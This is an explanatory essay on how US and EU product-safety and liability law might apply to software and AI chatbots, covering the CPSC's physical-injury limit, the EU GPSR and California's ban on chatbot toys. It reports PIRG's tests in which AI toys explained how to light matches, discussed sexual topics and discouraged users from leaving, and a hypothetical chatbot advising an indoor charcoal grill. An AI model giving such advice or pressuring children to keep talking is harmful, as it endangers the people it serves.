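# Can product-safety law govern how software and AI models behave?

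## How product-safety law works and why software strains it

Product-safety law requires products to be safe before sale, lets authorities act against dangerous ones, and makes producers pay for harm. It developed around physical household goods such as toys, ladders and kitchen appliances. In the United States, the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees most of these goods. The European Union's main general product-safety law is *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the General Product Safety Regulation (GPSR). It has applied since 13 December 2024 and covers risks that EU laws on particular kinds of goods do not address.

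Software now runs many household products, and some consumer products are entirely software. The European Commission (2020) identified gaps in EU safety legislation for artificial intelligence, connected devices and robots, and EU lawmakers have since replaced their general safety rules and their liability rules. The US product-safety statute dates from 1972, and Congress last made major changes to it in 2008.

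Two hypothetical products show the difficulty. In the first, a connected heater overheats because its maker sent out an over-the-air update (a software change delivered through a network) that contained a programming error. In the second, a user asks a chatbot how to warm a cold bedroom, and it recommends bringing in a charcoal grill, which would fill the room with carbon monoxide. The chatbot contains no programming error. Its dangerous answer came from a model, a trained AI system whose behavior comes from learned numbers (weights) rather than hand-written rules.

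### The three instruments

Under Article 5 of the EU's GPSR, manufacturers, importers and distributors have a general duty to put only safe products on the market. A product is safe if, in normal or reasonably foreseeable use, it presents no risk or only the minimum risks compatible with that use and with a high level of protection for consumers. US federal law has no duty this broad. It sets rules for particular products, bans some, and relies mainly on recalls and lawsuits for the rest.

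Regulators can also order corrective action against a dangerous product, such as a warning, a stop to sales, a repair or a recall. In the United States, this power comes from section 15 of the Consumer Product Safety Act (*15 USC 2064*). After a hearing, the CPSC may order a company to stop distributing a product, notify the public, and repair the product, replace it or refund its price. The CPSC must first find a "substantial product hazard", which is either a breach of a safety rule or a defect that creates a substantial risk of injury to the public. The number of defective products and the severity of the risk both count towards that finding. The CPSC does not have to show that the benefits of a recall exceed its costs.

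Section 15(b) of the same act requires manufacturers, distributors and retailers to inform the CPSC immediately once they have reasonable grounds to conclude that a product breaks a safety rule, has a defect that might amount to a substantial product hazard, or exposes people to an unreasonable risk of death or serious injury. They must report even if the product has hurt nobody. The CPSC takes "immediately" to mean within 24 hours, but normally allows a company that is uncertain up to ten working days to investigate.

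Many reports lead to no corrective action, but failing to report can ruin a company. The appliance seller Royal Sovereign agreed to a civil penalty of $16,025,000, the statutory maximum, then pleaded guilty to a criminal charge and was fined another $8 million, according to Retail Consumer Products Law's *Criminal Sentencing in Royal Sovereign Case Underscores Staggering Consequences* (2026). The company closed permanently. In the EU, a manufacturer that has reason to believe its product is dangerous must immediately correct the problem, inform consumers and notify the authorities.

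Liability, the remaining instrument, works through the courts and only after someone has been harmed. US product liability is mostly state law, and judges draw on the Restatements, the American Law Institute's summaries of legal principles. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter in an open law casebook, reprints the 1965 rule that most states adopted, under which the seller of a defective, unreasonably dangerous product is liable for the physical harm it causes, even if the seller took all possible care.

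The EU reaches a similar result through its 2024 *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council on liability*, known as the New Product Liability Directive, which makes producers liable without fault and includes software among products. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the date by which EU states must write it into national law. If a product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, the court presumes the product was defective unless the producer rebuts that presumption. A recall counts as evidence of a defect but does not create the presumption.

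### Hazard, risk, defect and recall

A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as the heater's hot casing. The European Union defines risk as the combination of the probability that a hazard will cause harm and the severity of that harm. A heater that overheats every evening therefore poses a much greater risk than one that overheats once in ten million hours, even though the hazard is the same.

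A defect is a flaw in a product's making, design, warnings or instructions that makes it less safe than the law requires. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* sorts defects into three categories, and examples in the CPSC's regulations illustrate each. An appliance has a manufacturing defect if a production error leaves its casing electrically live. A kite made of conductive material has a design defect, because every kite built to plan can electrocute someone who flies it into a power line. A power tool sold without adequate safety warnings has a warning defect. A sharp knife can cut fingers but is not defective, because it needs to be sharp to be useful. Courts and agencies use several tests to decide whether a product is defective, and the tests do not always give the same answer.

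A recall is a corrective action aimed at products already in users' hands, though its legal definition varies between statutes. A withdrawal stops goods that are still in the supply chain. The usual remedies in a recall are repair, replacement and refund. US law allows a smaller refund once the buyer has had the product for a year. EU rules require an effective, free and timely remedy, and they bar companies from softening recall notices with terms such as "voluntary" or "precautionary".

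### What the rules take for granted

Legislators wrote product-safety rules for goods that leave a factory in batches. They could assume that the units were identical, that the sale happened at a fixed moment, that an expert could locate the fault, that the harm was bodily, and that the buyer could send the product back.

A US recall notice must normally give the product's model number, the number of units affected and the dates of manufacture and sale. The CPSC's *Recall Checklist* has companies identify the affected date codes and isolate their inventory. This works when all heaters from a production run behave alike. Once heaters take updates, two units from the same pallet can run different software, and an old heater that has downloaded the faulty version is dangerous while a new one that has never gone online is safe. The maker can get around this by listing software versions instead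 of date codes. With the chatbot, the maker cannot isolate a bad batch even by software version, because all users may share a single copy of the model and still receive different answers. The output depends on the wording of the question, the earlier conversation and usually chance.

Many product-safety duties are tied to the moment of sale. In US law, the Restatement's test is whether a product was defective "at the time of sale or distribution". The EU equivalent is the moment a product is placed on the market, which businesses must determine separately for every unit, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025). *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that the EU's official guide to product rules requires manufacturers to foresee the risks of built-in software at that moment.

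The connected heater was safe when sold, but its maker made it dangerous a year and a half later. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, concludes that safety assessment cannot stop at initial delivery. The New Product Liability Directive moves in that direction by treating a product as within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can update it. A chatbot that runs on its developer's servers is never delivered in the ordinary sense. The developer can replace the model overnight under the same name, including for companies that have built products on it.

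Texas courts do not generally accept a malfunction alone as proof of a defect, so the claimant has to identify a specific one. In one case, Tiburicio Ledesma lost control of a new Ford pickup with about 4,100 miles on it, and the rear axle assembly came apart. Ledesma argued that the axle failure caused the crash, while Ford argued that the crash broke the axle. A jury awarded Ledesma $215,380, but in 2007 the Supreme Court of Texas ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not asked the jury whether the truck departed from Ford's own specifications.

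Safety regulators are less strict about this than courts. In another of the CPSC's examples, a garage exhaust fan fails to switch on when carbon monoxide builds up. The fan is defective because people rely on it, even though nobody knows why it fails. Risk Management Magazine's *The Importance of Timely Product Safety Reporting* (2026) stresses that a company's duty to report also arises before it has found a root cause. The heater case would meet even the Texas test, since engineers can compare the old code with the new and find the faulty line.

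The assumption that harm is bodily also fits the heater, which burns people and sets fire to curtains. Many other software failures cause people to lose data, money or privacy, but the US definition of a substantial product hazard refers only to injury. EU law also covers some non-physical harms. The European Commission's guidelines include risks to mental health, such as depression, anxiety and poor sleep. The New Product Liability Directive provides compensation for medically recognized psychological damage and the loss of personal data files, but excludes privacy infringements, discrimination and purely economic loss. The chatbot case is unusual because the injury would be physical but would come from the grill, and only if the user acted on the advice.

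The GPSR defines a recall as a measure aimed at getting the product back from the consumer, and a US refund order assumes there was a purchase price. Software can make the remedy easier for the heater, because a second update can repair every heater that is online without anyone sending one back. A chatbot user has nothing to send back and may have paid nothing, but the chatbot's developer can change the model or switch it off on its own servers. The developer loses that option with an open-weight model, because anyone can download, copy and run the weights without the developer.

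### Failure without a bug

A coding error in a heater still resembles a loose wire. Someone wrote a wrong instruction, and correcting it removes the fault. The chatbot's answer about the grill did not come from a wrong instruction that someone wrote.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference between the two kinds of software to how developers make them. Engineers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power design a system to a precise specification and then show that it behaves as specified. Their evidence depends on the same inputs giving the same outputs. Developers of a generative model train it on enormous amounts of text with a simple objective, such as predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one), rather than writing out its behavior line by line. They find out afterwards what it can do. Nobody can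 yet trace cause and effect inside a large model the way an engineer traces a circuit. Lee and colleagues grant that traditional safety engineering already handles probabilities and systems that drift over time, so the difference is partly one of degree.

A model behavior failure is harmful output from a model that is running as built, with no broken part or conventional bug. It fits poorly into the usual defect categories. Nothing has gone wrong in manufacture, because the weights on the server are the ones the developer meant to release. There is also no faulty line of code to delete. Further training or a filter may make the grill answer rarer, but the developer can only show this by asking the model many questions and counting the bad answers.

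Some existing rules can apply to software that has no bug. The GPSR's safety test is based on risk and does not mention defects, and a safety assessment must consider, among other things, a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities". In the US, it is disputed whether a chatbot counts as a consumer product. If it does, its developer might have to report an unreasonable risk of serious injury without knowing of any defect. Outside an emergency action in court, however, the CPSC could not order a recall until it had found a defect or a broken rule. Under its regulations, a product built exactly as designed can still be defective if the design itself presents a risk of injury.

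### Five views

Lawyers, regulators and researchers disagree about what follows from this mismatch. The narrowest view is that safety law covers software only where it can cause physical injury, which includes the heater but excludes most of what a chatbot does. EU lawmakers have taken the broader position that software is a product and must itself be safe. Others would rely mostly on liability after harm occurs, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that negligence and products liability law already offer the basic tools. Some argue that a model's output is information, speech or a service, and therefore falls outside product law. Others think AI needs a different kind of regime, for reasons like those in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), which argues that systems that adapt, act autonomously and are hard to inspect undermine the assumptions of traditional liability law.

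## The view that safety law reaches software only through physical injury

The CPSC holds the narrowest of these views. It will act on software that makes a product burn, cut, shock or poison someone, and it leaves other harms to other agencies. Feldman (2026) defended this position to toy makers in *Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman of the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission*. The agency has held much the same position since 2018, when it first asked how internet-connected household goods might hurt people.

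### The words of the statute

The Consumer Product Safety Act defines a consumer product as "any article, or component part thereof" that a company makes or distributes for consumers to use at home, at school, in recreation or elsewhere. The definition covers goods for a consumer's personal use as well as goods for sale, so a free product can qualify. The Act defines "risk of injury" as "a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness".

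Software inside a device easily fits the first definition because it is a component part of an article. The connected heater's faulty update, for example, changed one of the heater's components. Standalone software is a harder case. In everyday English an article is a physical thing, and in 2015 a federal appeals court read the word that way in a trade statute, holding in *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* that digital models of teeth sent into the United States over the internet were not "articles". That ruling does not settle what the word means in the Consumer Product Safety Act, but a chatbot developer would surely cite it. An opponent could answer that Congress wrote the Act broadly in 1972, when it had no reason to think about standalone software.

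CPSC staff have mostly avoided the question by tying the agency's authority to the device. They wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning In Consumer Products* (2021) that no statute authorizes the CPSC to regulate AI applications specifically, but that consumer products with AI built into them fall within its authority. On that reasoning, the chatbot that recommends a charcoal grill is outside the CPSC's authority while it runs in a web browser. If a company puts the same chatbot in a teddy bear, the bear is certainly an article, and the dispute is then about what counts as an injury and what caused it.

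### Safe products that become dangerous

*The Internet of Things and Consumer Product Hazards* (2018), the agency's March notice of a public hearing on connected products, separated two problems. Some connected products are hazardous from the start, such as a cooktop that its owner can switch on from another town. Regulators already know how to deal with those because the flaw is in the design. Other products are safe when the consumer gets them but become hazardous later, through "malicious, incorrect, or careless changes to operational code". The agency called this "hazardization". Its examples included a robotic vacuum cleaner that suddenly runs much faster than expected and a home security system that shuts down after a failed update and disables the smoke alarms without the owner's knowledge.

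The concept of hazardization helps correct the assumption that a product's safety is fixed at the moment of sale, and it describes the heater exactly. But it did not expand the kinds of harm the agency would consider. The notice listed fire, burns, shock, falls, cuts, bruises and chemical exposure, and excluded privacy and personal data security, even as topics for the hearing.

Thirteen organizations testified on 16 May 2018, and others sent written comments. Several told the agency to stay within its statute and leave children's privacy to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). Others replied that consumers had privacy and data security in mind when they called a connected device unsafe. Most preferred voluntary standards to regulation, though one wanted every manufacturer to have proof that its code was reasonably safe.

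Commissioner Elliot Kaye, a Democrat who had chaired the agency under President Obama, published his own nonbinding proposals with his adviser the following January. *A Framework of Safety for the Internet of Things* (Kaye and Midgett, 2019) defined consumer product safety as the prevention of death, physical injury or illness from mechanical contact, electricity, heat or toxic exposure. Kaye therefore limited safety to bodily harm, even though he wanted manufacturers to take software much more seriously. He and Midgett asked manufacturers to assess the risks of every software update, to prefer physical safeguards to software ones where possible, and to tell buyers how long support would last. They also included accidents that begin when a device distracts its user or cuts the user off from their surroundings.

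In *Status Report on the Internet of Things (IoT) and Consumer Product Safety* (September 2019), CPSC staff set privacy aside "absent an associated unreasonable risk of injury" and distinguished keeping data secret from keeping it accurate and available. Secrecy is usually outside the CPSC's mandate, but accuracy and availability can fall within it because a machine may become dangerous when someone alters its data or software. For example, the CPSC might look for the security defect that let a hacker shut down an elderly person's heating on a bitterly cold day, but it would have no injury to act on if the hacker only copied the household's data.

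The staff named four causes of hazardization: hacking, defective third-party software, defective updates from the manufacturer, and consumers' own changes. They also noted that connected products could make recalls more effective. The CPSC has overseen recalls in which the remedy was a software update. But the staff worried that a manufacturer might repair a dangerous product over the internet without telling anyone, including the agency.

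One of the staff's examples is harder to classify. A faulty update to a GPS watch sends the wearer into a hazardous area, where the wearer falls. Staff described such injuries as "facilitated by, but not directly caused by, the connected device". The watch supplies bad information and a person acts on it, as with the chatbot and the charcoal grill, but the watch itself does not burn or cut anyone. Staff called this a challenge and did not say how the agency should meet it.

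### Screening products for AI

The 2021 staff report on machine learning proposed a four-step program. Staff would screen products for AI, assess what the AI does, analyze how people might foreseeably interact with it and what could result, and monitor whether the product stays within set limits as it changes. By then the agency had hired a chief technologist and formed a working group, and more than 200 people attended its online forum on the subject in March 2021.

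For the screening step, students and professors at Worcester Polytechnic Institute helped by proposing that a product is capable of AI if it has data sources, algorithms, computation and connections. It is capable of machine learning if it can monitor its own outputs, model changes and adapt its behavior over time. These criteria are broad and would probably cover many connected thermostats. For the later steps, CPSC staff wrote that they would have to develop ways to assess what an AI component does and how that affects safety.

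The monitoring step suits a product whose behavior changes as it learns or receives updates. Panelists at the forum had warned that such a product is difficult to evaluate after an accident because it may have changed since. A conversational toy can pose a different problem, since its answers may get worse within a single conversation even without an update. Staff listed "dangerous interactions among the system, user, and environment" among their concerns, a phrase broad enough to include a child talking to a toy. But the report was a staff proposal that the Commission had neither reviewed nor accepted.

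### The Kumma bear

Four years later, the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund tested the kind of product the staff had been planning for. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four toys with AI chatbots for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the group's 40th toy-safety report. The toys were the teddy bear Kumma from the Singapore company FoloToy, Curio's Grok, Little Learners' Robot MINI and the Miko 3. Companies market AI toys for children aged 3 to 12, although most of the toys use the same technology as chatbots for adults.

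The safeguards varied from toy to toy. Some toys told the researchers where a child could find matches or knives. Two sometimes discouraged the researchers from leaving. One surprised them by joining a nearby conversation. Combs (2025) reported that Kumma gave detailed instructions for lighting a match and discussed sexual topics in conversations of more than ten minutes. Hinduja (2026) writes in *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer* that Kumma's safeguards held at first but broke down as the exchange went on.

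AFP reported that the researchers had raised the subject of "kink" themselves. According to Futurism's *Bear Market*, Kumma then explained it at length and asked the user what would be most fun to explore. Tests like these, in which adults probed four toys, show what a toy can say but not how often a child would hear it.

FoloToy suspended sales of all its products and began a safety audit. OpenAI cut off the company's access to its models for policy violations, as OPB reported in *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). FoloToy later said it was gradually restoring sales after a full week of review and testing, according to Gizmodo's *AI Teddy Bear That Talked Fetishes and Knives Is Back*. AFP found the bear, Kumma, on the company's website at the same $99 price, with OpenAI's model replaced by a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

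Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, took up the findings in a letter to FoloToy, Mattel and four other toy companies on 17 December 2025. They asked what safeguards the companies had. The letter, which Blackburn's office published in *Blackburn & Blumenthal Press Toy Makers on AI-Powered Toys* (2025), also accused the companies of designing toys to be addictive and of collecting sensitive data.

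In January 2026 three Democrats, Maria Cantwell, Amy Klobuchar and Ed Markey, wrote to Feldman at the CPSC. They asked what the agency had done to make sure AI toys were safe for young children, how many were in circulation, what independent testing the toys went through before sale, and what further authority the agency needed from Congress. They wanted answers by 31 January. The letter appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Klobuchar, Markey Raise Concerns on the Use of AI in Toys*.

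### "Not a content regulator"

In a speech at Toy Fair, an industry trade show, on 16 February 2026, Feldman described a "mission reset" at the CPSC, with fewer new rules and more enforcement against dangerous goods, especially those from China. He said the agency had issued a record 542 recalls and safety warnings in 2025.

On AI, Feldman said the CPSC's duty to protect people from unreasonable risks of injury had always meant physical injury. He said the agency "is not a content regulator" and is neither equipped nor authorized to evaluate mental, emotional or psychological harm. He also excluded physical harm unless "a product's physical characteristics or operation" proximately caused it, meaning closely enough for the law to assign responsibility. Going further, he said, would be a "novel expansion of the agency's mandate" and might exceed the authority Congress had granted.

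Within those limits, Feldman said the CPSC can act against an AI toy that creates an unreasonable risk of physical injury, as it would against any other toy. He also reminded manufacturers to report any harm they hear about. The senators' last question was whether the agency needs more authority, and his response implies that it does not. On testing, he pointed to existing law and the federal toy standard, ASTM F963, and encouraged industry to take the lead in writing new standards. Someone had already told the agency in 2018 that F963 did not identify the physical hazards of internet-connected toys. Feldman did not say how many AI toys are on the market.

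He did say that the agency's data contained no evidence that AI in toys had injured any child. That counts for something, but perhaps not much, because the toys were new and the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS), one of the agency's main sources, relies on emergency-room records. If a child burned a hand after a toy bear explained how to strike a match, the hospital might well record the match without learning of the bear's role. Several people had suggested in 2018 that the CPSC add a label for connected products to its injury data. PIRG had not found an injured child either, though, and its evidence consisted of conversations. The agency does not have to wait for an injury, because the law lets it act on a substantial risk of one.

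### Is talking part of how a toy operates?

The best argument for the limit is that an agency has only the powers that Congress gave it. Congress wrote about articles and injury, and CPSC officials from both parties have understood injury to mean bodily harm. Federal courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes after the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* in 2024, so a toy company would have a good chance of defeating a bold new interpretation. But the text is less clear than Feldman suggested, and his reading depends heavily on the agency's past practice. The Act's definition of "risk of injury" does not contain the word "physical", and its term "illness" could include mental illness.

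The limits of the CPSC's expertise are another reason for restraint. Its staff know how to test whether a toy contains lead or breaks into pieces that could choke a child, but judging whether a conversation harms a five-year-old is a job for psychologists. Hinduja, who studies how young people use technology, writes that researchers have very little data about AI toys. The agency would struggle to say how much of this kind of harm makes a toy unsafe.

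Another argument for this view is free expression. The CPSC can act against a picture book because its ink contains lead, but it does not act over a story in which the hero plays with matches, and few people would want it to. If officials could recall a talking toy bear for what it says, they would have to decide which sentences are unsafe for children, and they could use that power against opinions they disliked.

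Critics can accept the physical-injury test and still object to how Feldman applies it. If a talking bear tells a child how to light a match and the child is burned, the injury is physical. It also arguably results from the toy's "operation", to use Feldman's word, because the toy is made to talk when switched on. The agency already accepts, in its example of the garage exhaust fan, that a product can be defective because people rely on it. It also treats bad instructions, which are only words, as a possible defect.

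A defender of the limit would say that a product's instructions concern the product, whereas the bear was talking about matches that somebody else had left in a kitchen drawer. The defender would also say that the child's own decision comes between the advice and the burn. That second point is weak when the child is four, because proximate cause depends largely on what a company could foresee, and a toy maker can foresee that a small child will do what a favorite toy suggests. So the critics have a good argument about matches and knives, but it does not cover the sexual conversations, or toys that press a child to keep playing, because any harm there would be to the child's mind.

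### Who decides at the CPSC

Feldman's opinion matters more than one commissioner's normally would because he became the CPSC's sole commissioner in August 2025. The agency has seats for five. President Trump removed its three Democratic members that May, and the only other Republican left in August. The administration also proposed that year to move the agency's work into the Department of Health and Human Services. Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* describes more than a year of cuts and quotes former staff who fear the agency is weaker than ever.

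Feldman was still Acting Chairman on 3 September 2026, when Senator Markey's office (2026) released a letter that accused him of exceeding the agency's jurisdiction in another area. The CPSC was pressing hospitals for emergency-room records with patients' names and addresses as part of its overhaul of NEISS, which Feldman had presented in his speech as a way to get better injury data. The letter objected that the records would cover many injuries unrelated to consumer products.

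His speech is not a regulation, and a later chairman could take a different view of talking toys, subject to court review. Congress could also change the statute. Murray and colleagues mention that Senator Rick Scott introduced a bill in October 2025 that could give the CPSC more direct power to order recalls. That power would not by itself change which harms count under the statute.

### California's ban

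California has avoided the problem by banning the toys through Senate Bill 867, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. He also signed a law that day limiting how long minors can talk to chatbots, as Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

The enacted text, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), prohibits making or selling a toy that includes a "companion chatbot". It defines this as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. The definition excludes customer-service bots, video-game characters that keep to the game, and ordinary voice assistants. It defines a toy as a physical product for children under 16 to play with. An earlier draft, in CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026), set the age at 18.

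Because the text gives no start date, the ban takes effect on 1 January 2027 under California's usual rule for new statutes. It expires on 1 January 2031. Belsky (2026), in *When a toy becomes a friend*, still described it as a future measure in early December. Violations carry the same civil liability as breaches of Senate Bill 243, the state's 2025 law on companion chatbots. A person injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

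Proving that a company broke this law requires only showing that its toy contains the chatbot. Nobody has to find a defect or decide whether talking is part of the toy's operation. A person who sues must show an injury, but it need not be physical. The ban still depends on the object, since a tablet doesn't become a toy when a child uses the same chatbot on it. The law doesn't require a recall, so families can keep the bears they already own.

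The state Senate passed the bill 39 to 0. The children's advocacy group Children Now sponsored it. The California Legislature lists the Civil Justice Association of California and the California Retailers Association as opponents. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) called the approach overly broad and warned that it would deny children useful technology.

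Hinduja objects that a four-year ban will leave researchers knowing as little in 2031 as they do now. He thinks the Kumma episode shows that public scrutiny works, because FoloToy withdrew the bear after PIRG published its findings. But about a week later, FoloToy decided on its own that the bear was safe to sell again. Advocates are now asking other states to ban AI toys, as Common Dreams reported in *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons* (2026) during the Christmas shopping season.

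## The view that software is a product and must itself be safe

California and the CPSC both regulate the talking teddy bear, although they disagree about what could make it unsafe. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, says that the chatbot itself is a product. On this view, a company must ensure its chatbot is safe before offering it to consumers, whether they use it in a toy, on a phone or in a web browser. The Commission bases this view on the GPSR, whose definition of a product does not mention software.

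### "Any item"

Article 3 of the GPSR defines a product as "any item" that a business supplies or makes available and that consumers are meant or likely to use. The item can be free, and it can reach the consumer "in the context of providing a service". The definition does not require it to be a physical object. The amended version of 29 May keeps the words "any item" (European Union, 2026).

Most product lawyers originally thought that the GPSR covered software only as a component of a physical product, according to *Application of the General Product Safety Regulation to Software*, a note from the Irish law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. Commission officials began to disagree in 2024, in oral statements that the law firm Cooley reported hearing in its client alert *European Commission* (2024). On 27 November 2024, 16 days before the GPSR began to apply, the Commission wrote in a Q&A document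 that the regulation covers "physical or digital products too, including software".

A later version of that document, the European Commission's *EU General Product Safety Regulation Frequently asked questions (FAQ)*, explains that the definition is broad enough to cover intangible items such as standalone software, but that the GPSR regulates only the safety aspects of software. A budgeting app that loses its users' money may break other laws, but the financial loss alone does not make it a dangerous product.

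The European Commission named apps and chatbots as examples of products in its November 2025 guidelines, and it has not changed that position since. Its *EU legal product safety framework and General Product Safety Regulation* (2026), a set of slides from July, lists standalone software as a covered product alongside furniture, sports equipment and stationery.

The Commission also takes a broader view of harm than the CPSC. Its guidelines count risks to mental health, including harm to consumers' cognitive abilities. The GPSR's recitals, introductory paragraphs that explain the law but do not create duties on their own, give this view some support. One recital quotes the World Health Organization's definition of health, which includes mental and social well-being. Another says that safety assessments should consider the risk that digitally connected products pose to mental health, especially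 children's.

### How software enters the safety assessment

Article 6 of the GPSR lists what a company must consider when it assesses a product's safety, and several of these factors are relevant to software. One is how products affect each other when people use them together. This includes "non-embedded items" that determine, change or complete the way another product works. An app that controls the connected heater from a phone seems to fit that description, so the heater's maker would have to consider the app too. The Commission's guidelines give the example of software, or a software update, that overheats a device by overworking its processor.

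Another factor is cybersecurity, where outside interference could make the product unsafe. The heater's maker has to consider both a hacker who turns up the temperature and what the heater does when it loses its internet connection. As with the CPSC staff's approach, the theft of personal data is not enough without a danger to someone's health or safety.

The last factor in the list is a product's ability to evolve, learn and predict, so a manufacturer has to consider how such a product might behave later as well as on the day of sale. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reviewed the guidelines and concluded that companies must keep assessing even low-risk products with AI for new or changing risks.

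These factors cover what a company should examine but don't set the level of safety required. For many physical goods, technical standards set that level. If a bicycle meets a European standard that the EU has recognized for this purpose, the law presumes that it is safe with respect to the risks the standard covers. The Commission also lists childcare articles, lighters, gym equipment and laser products as having such standards. Where no recognized standard or national rule covers a risk, the company must show that the product is safe, using sources such as international standards, industry codes, the state of the art and consumers' reasonable expectations. A chatbot developer would probably have to do this for most of its chatbot's output.

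Article 6 also provides that a product is not dangerous merely because a safer one is available. A chatbot would therefore not be dangerous merely because a rival's chatbot recommends the charcoal grill half as often. The authority would still have to decide whether the chatbot's rate of bad answers was an acceptable minimum risk, and the GPSR gives no figure for that.

### What a chatbot maker would have to do

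Suppose a California company developed the chatbot that recommends the grill. The GPSR applies only if the company targets consumers in the EU. Having a website that Europeans can open is not enough. But if the company offers its chatbot in Polish and takes payment in zlotys, it is probably targeting Poland. Whether the chatbot is free makes no difference. The GPSR does not cover a tool meant only for professionals unless consumers are also likely to use it.

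Before launch, the developer must carry out a risk analysis. The Commission expects it to cover every risk the developer identifies, however small. For a general-purpose chatbot, the list could be very long, since people ask about such things as medicines, wiring and mushrooms. The entry for carbon monoxide, for example, would describe the developer's countermeasures, such as additional training or a filter, and its test results.

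The analysis goes into a technical file, together with a general description of the product and the characteristics that matter for its safety. The developer must keep the file up to date, hold it for ten years after the product reaches the market and show it to the authorities on request. One file can cover a whole product model in the commercial sense, so the developer does not need a file for each user. But the Commission says that versions whose features differ in ways that may affect safety need separate files. A company that offers a fast model, a slower one and a mode for teenagers might therefore need three files. The Commission's optional template for the file has spaces for the product's material and composition and for pictures of the product and its packaging.

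The company must also have a "responsible person" in the EU, which can be a business, so that national authorities can reach someone there. The responsible person checks that the technical file exists, supplies it to the authorities, warns them of risks and cooperates in fixing problems. For a kettle from China, it is often the importer, or sometimes the warehouse that ships the parcels. A chatbot doesn't pass through a warehouse, so its developer would probably use an EU subsidiary or appoint a representative by written mandate.

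The labelling rules fit software much less well. A product must carry a type, batch or serial number and the names and addresses of the manufacturer and the responsible person. If the product cannot carry this information, the information must appear on the packaging or in an accompanying document. The Commission's FAQ says that digital labels can supplement physical ones but cannot replace them, and its slides of July 2026 repeat that digital labelling alone is "NOT sufficient". Neither makes an exception for software. If these statements are taken literally, the developer would have to label something physical. A court could avoid that result by treating the chatbot's screen as the product, so that a name and address in the settings menu would count as being on the product.

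After launch, the developer must give consumers a way to complain about safety, such as a telephone number, an email address or a section of its website. It must investigate complaints that the product is dangerous and keep a register of them, deleting personal data after five years at most. This is probably one of the easier duties for a software company, because many already have a button for reporting a bad answer, but it would be difficult to pick out the safety complaints from a very large number of reports.

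If the developer learns of an accident, it must report it without undue delay to the authorities of the country where it happened. The duty covers deaths and serious effects on health, including illness and chronic conditions. A report is not an admission of liability. Companies file reports through the Safety Business Gateway, a web portal for which the European Commission has issued separate guidelines.

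Article 20 first refers to an accident "caused by a product" and then requires manufacturers to report occurrences "associated with the use of a product". Suppose a family in Lyon brings a grill indoors on a chatbot's advice and is hospitalised with carbon monoxide poisoning. The poisoning is certainly associated with the use of the chatbot. The chatbot's developer might argue that the grill caused the poisoning, but a cautious company would report it.

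Finally, the developer must take corrective action and notify the authorities through the same portal if it has reason to believe its chatbot is dangerous. The Commission also tells companies to monitor whether a correction has worked. Its guidelines list recall, withdrawal, destruction, warnings and stopping sales as possible measures, although a developer would more likely retrain the model or change a filter. The authorities can demand progress reports and decide when the correction is complete.

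App stores might have duties too. Cooley understands the Commission to think that some stores could qualify as online marketplaces. If so, a national authority could order a store to remove a dangerous app from sale, and the store would have to act within two working days.

### More specific laws, and services

The Commission describes the GPSR as a safety net for risks that the EU's roughly 70 laws on particular products do not cover. For example, the Low Voltage Directive deals with a connected heater's electrical dangers, while the GPSR could cover the risks of its self-learning thermostat if the directive does not. The GPSR's rules on accident reports, online marketplaces and remedies after a recall can apply to the heater in either case.

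The EU's AI Act sets specific requirements for certain high-risk uses of AI. According to the Commission's guidelines, the General Product Safety Regulation (GPSR) covers the safety risks of low-risk AI products. The GPSR may therefore matter more for an ordinary consumer chatbot than for a heater, since few specific product laws cover the chatbot's answers.

The GPSR does not cover services, but it does cover products that consumers use during a service. The guidelines give examples such as rented bicycles, exercise machines in a gym, cosmetics in a salon and the ink in a tattoo studio. The Commission could compare a chatbot on its developer's servers to a gym's exercise machine, which customers operate themselves although it stays on the gym's premises.

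The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because a gym's treadmill is a separate object that the gym could sell, whereas a chatbot subscriber may receive nothing except access. If the software behind every online service is a product, the exclusion of services will exclude very little online. Bank websites and dating apps would be products. The Commission can reply that this matters less than it seems, because the GPSR would regulate only the health and safety risks of such software, and most banking websites have few.

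### The industry's objection

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, objected to this idea while the GPSR was still a proposal. In its Project DISCO blog post *No, standalone software isn't a "product"*, the CCIA said that some members of the European Parliament and governments in the Council wanted to extend the law to intangible items. It called this misguided and far beyond what the Commission originally proposed.

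CCIA argued that standalone software is very unlikely to injure people or damage property. That was more persuasive when CCIA made the argument. EU lawmakers reached political agreement on the GPSR on 28 November 2022, two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An app that advises millions of people on their health, homes and relationships has more ways to hurt someone than a calculator app does. CCIA also left out harm to mental health, which the recitals now mention. If an app is harmless, its risk analysis should be short, because the GPSR requires only as much detail as the product's complexity and risks call for.

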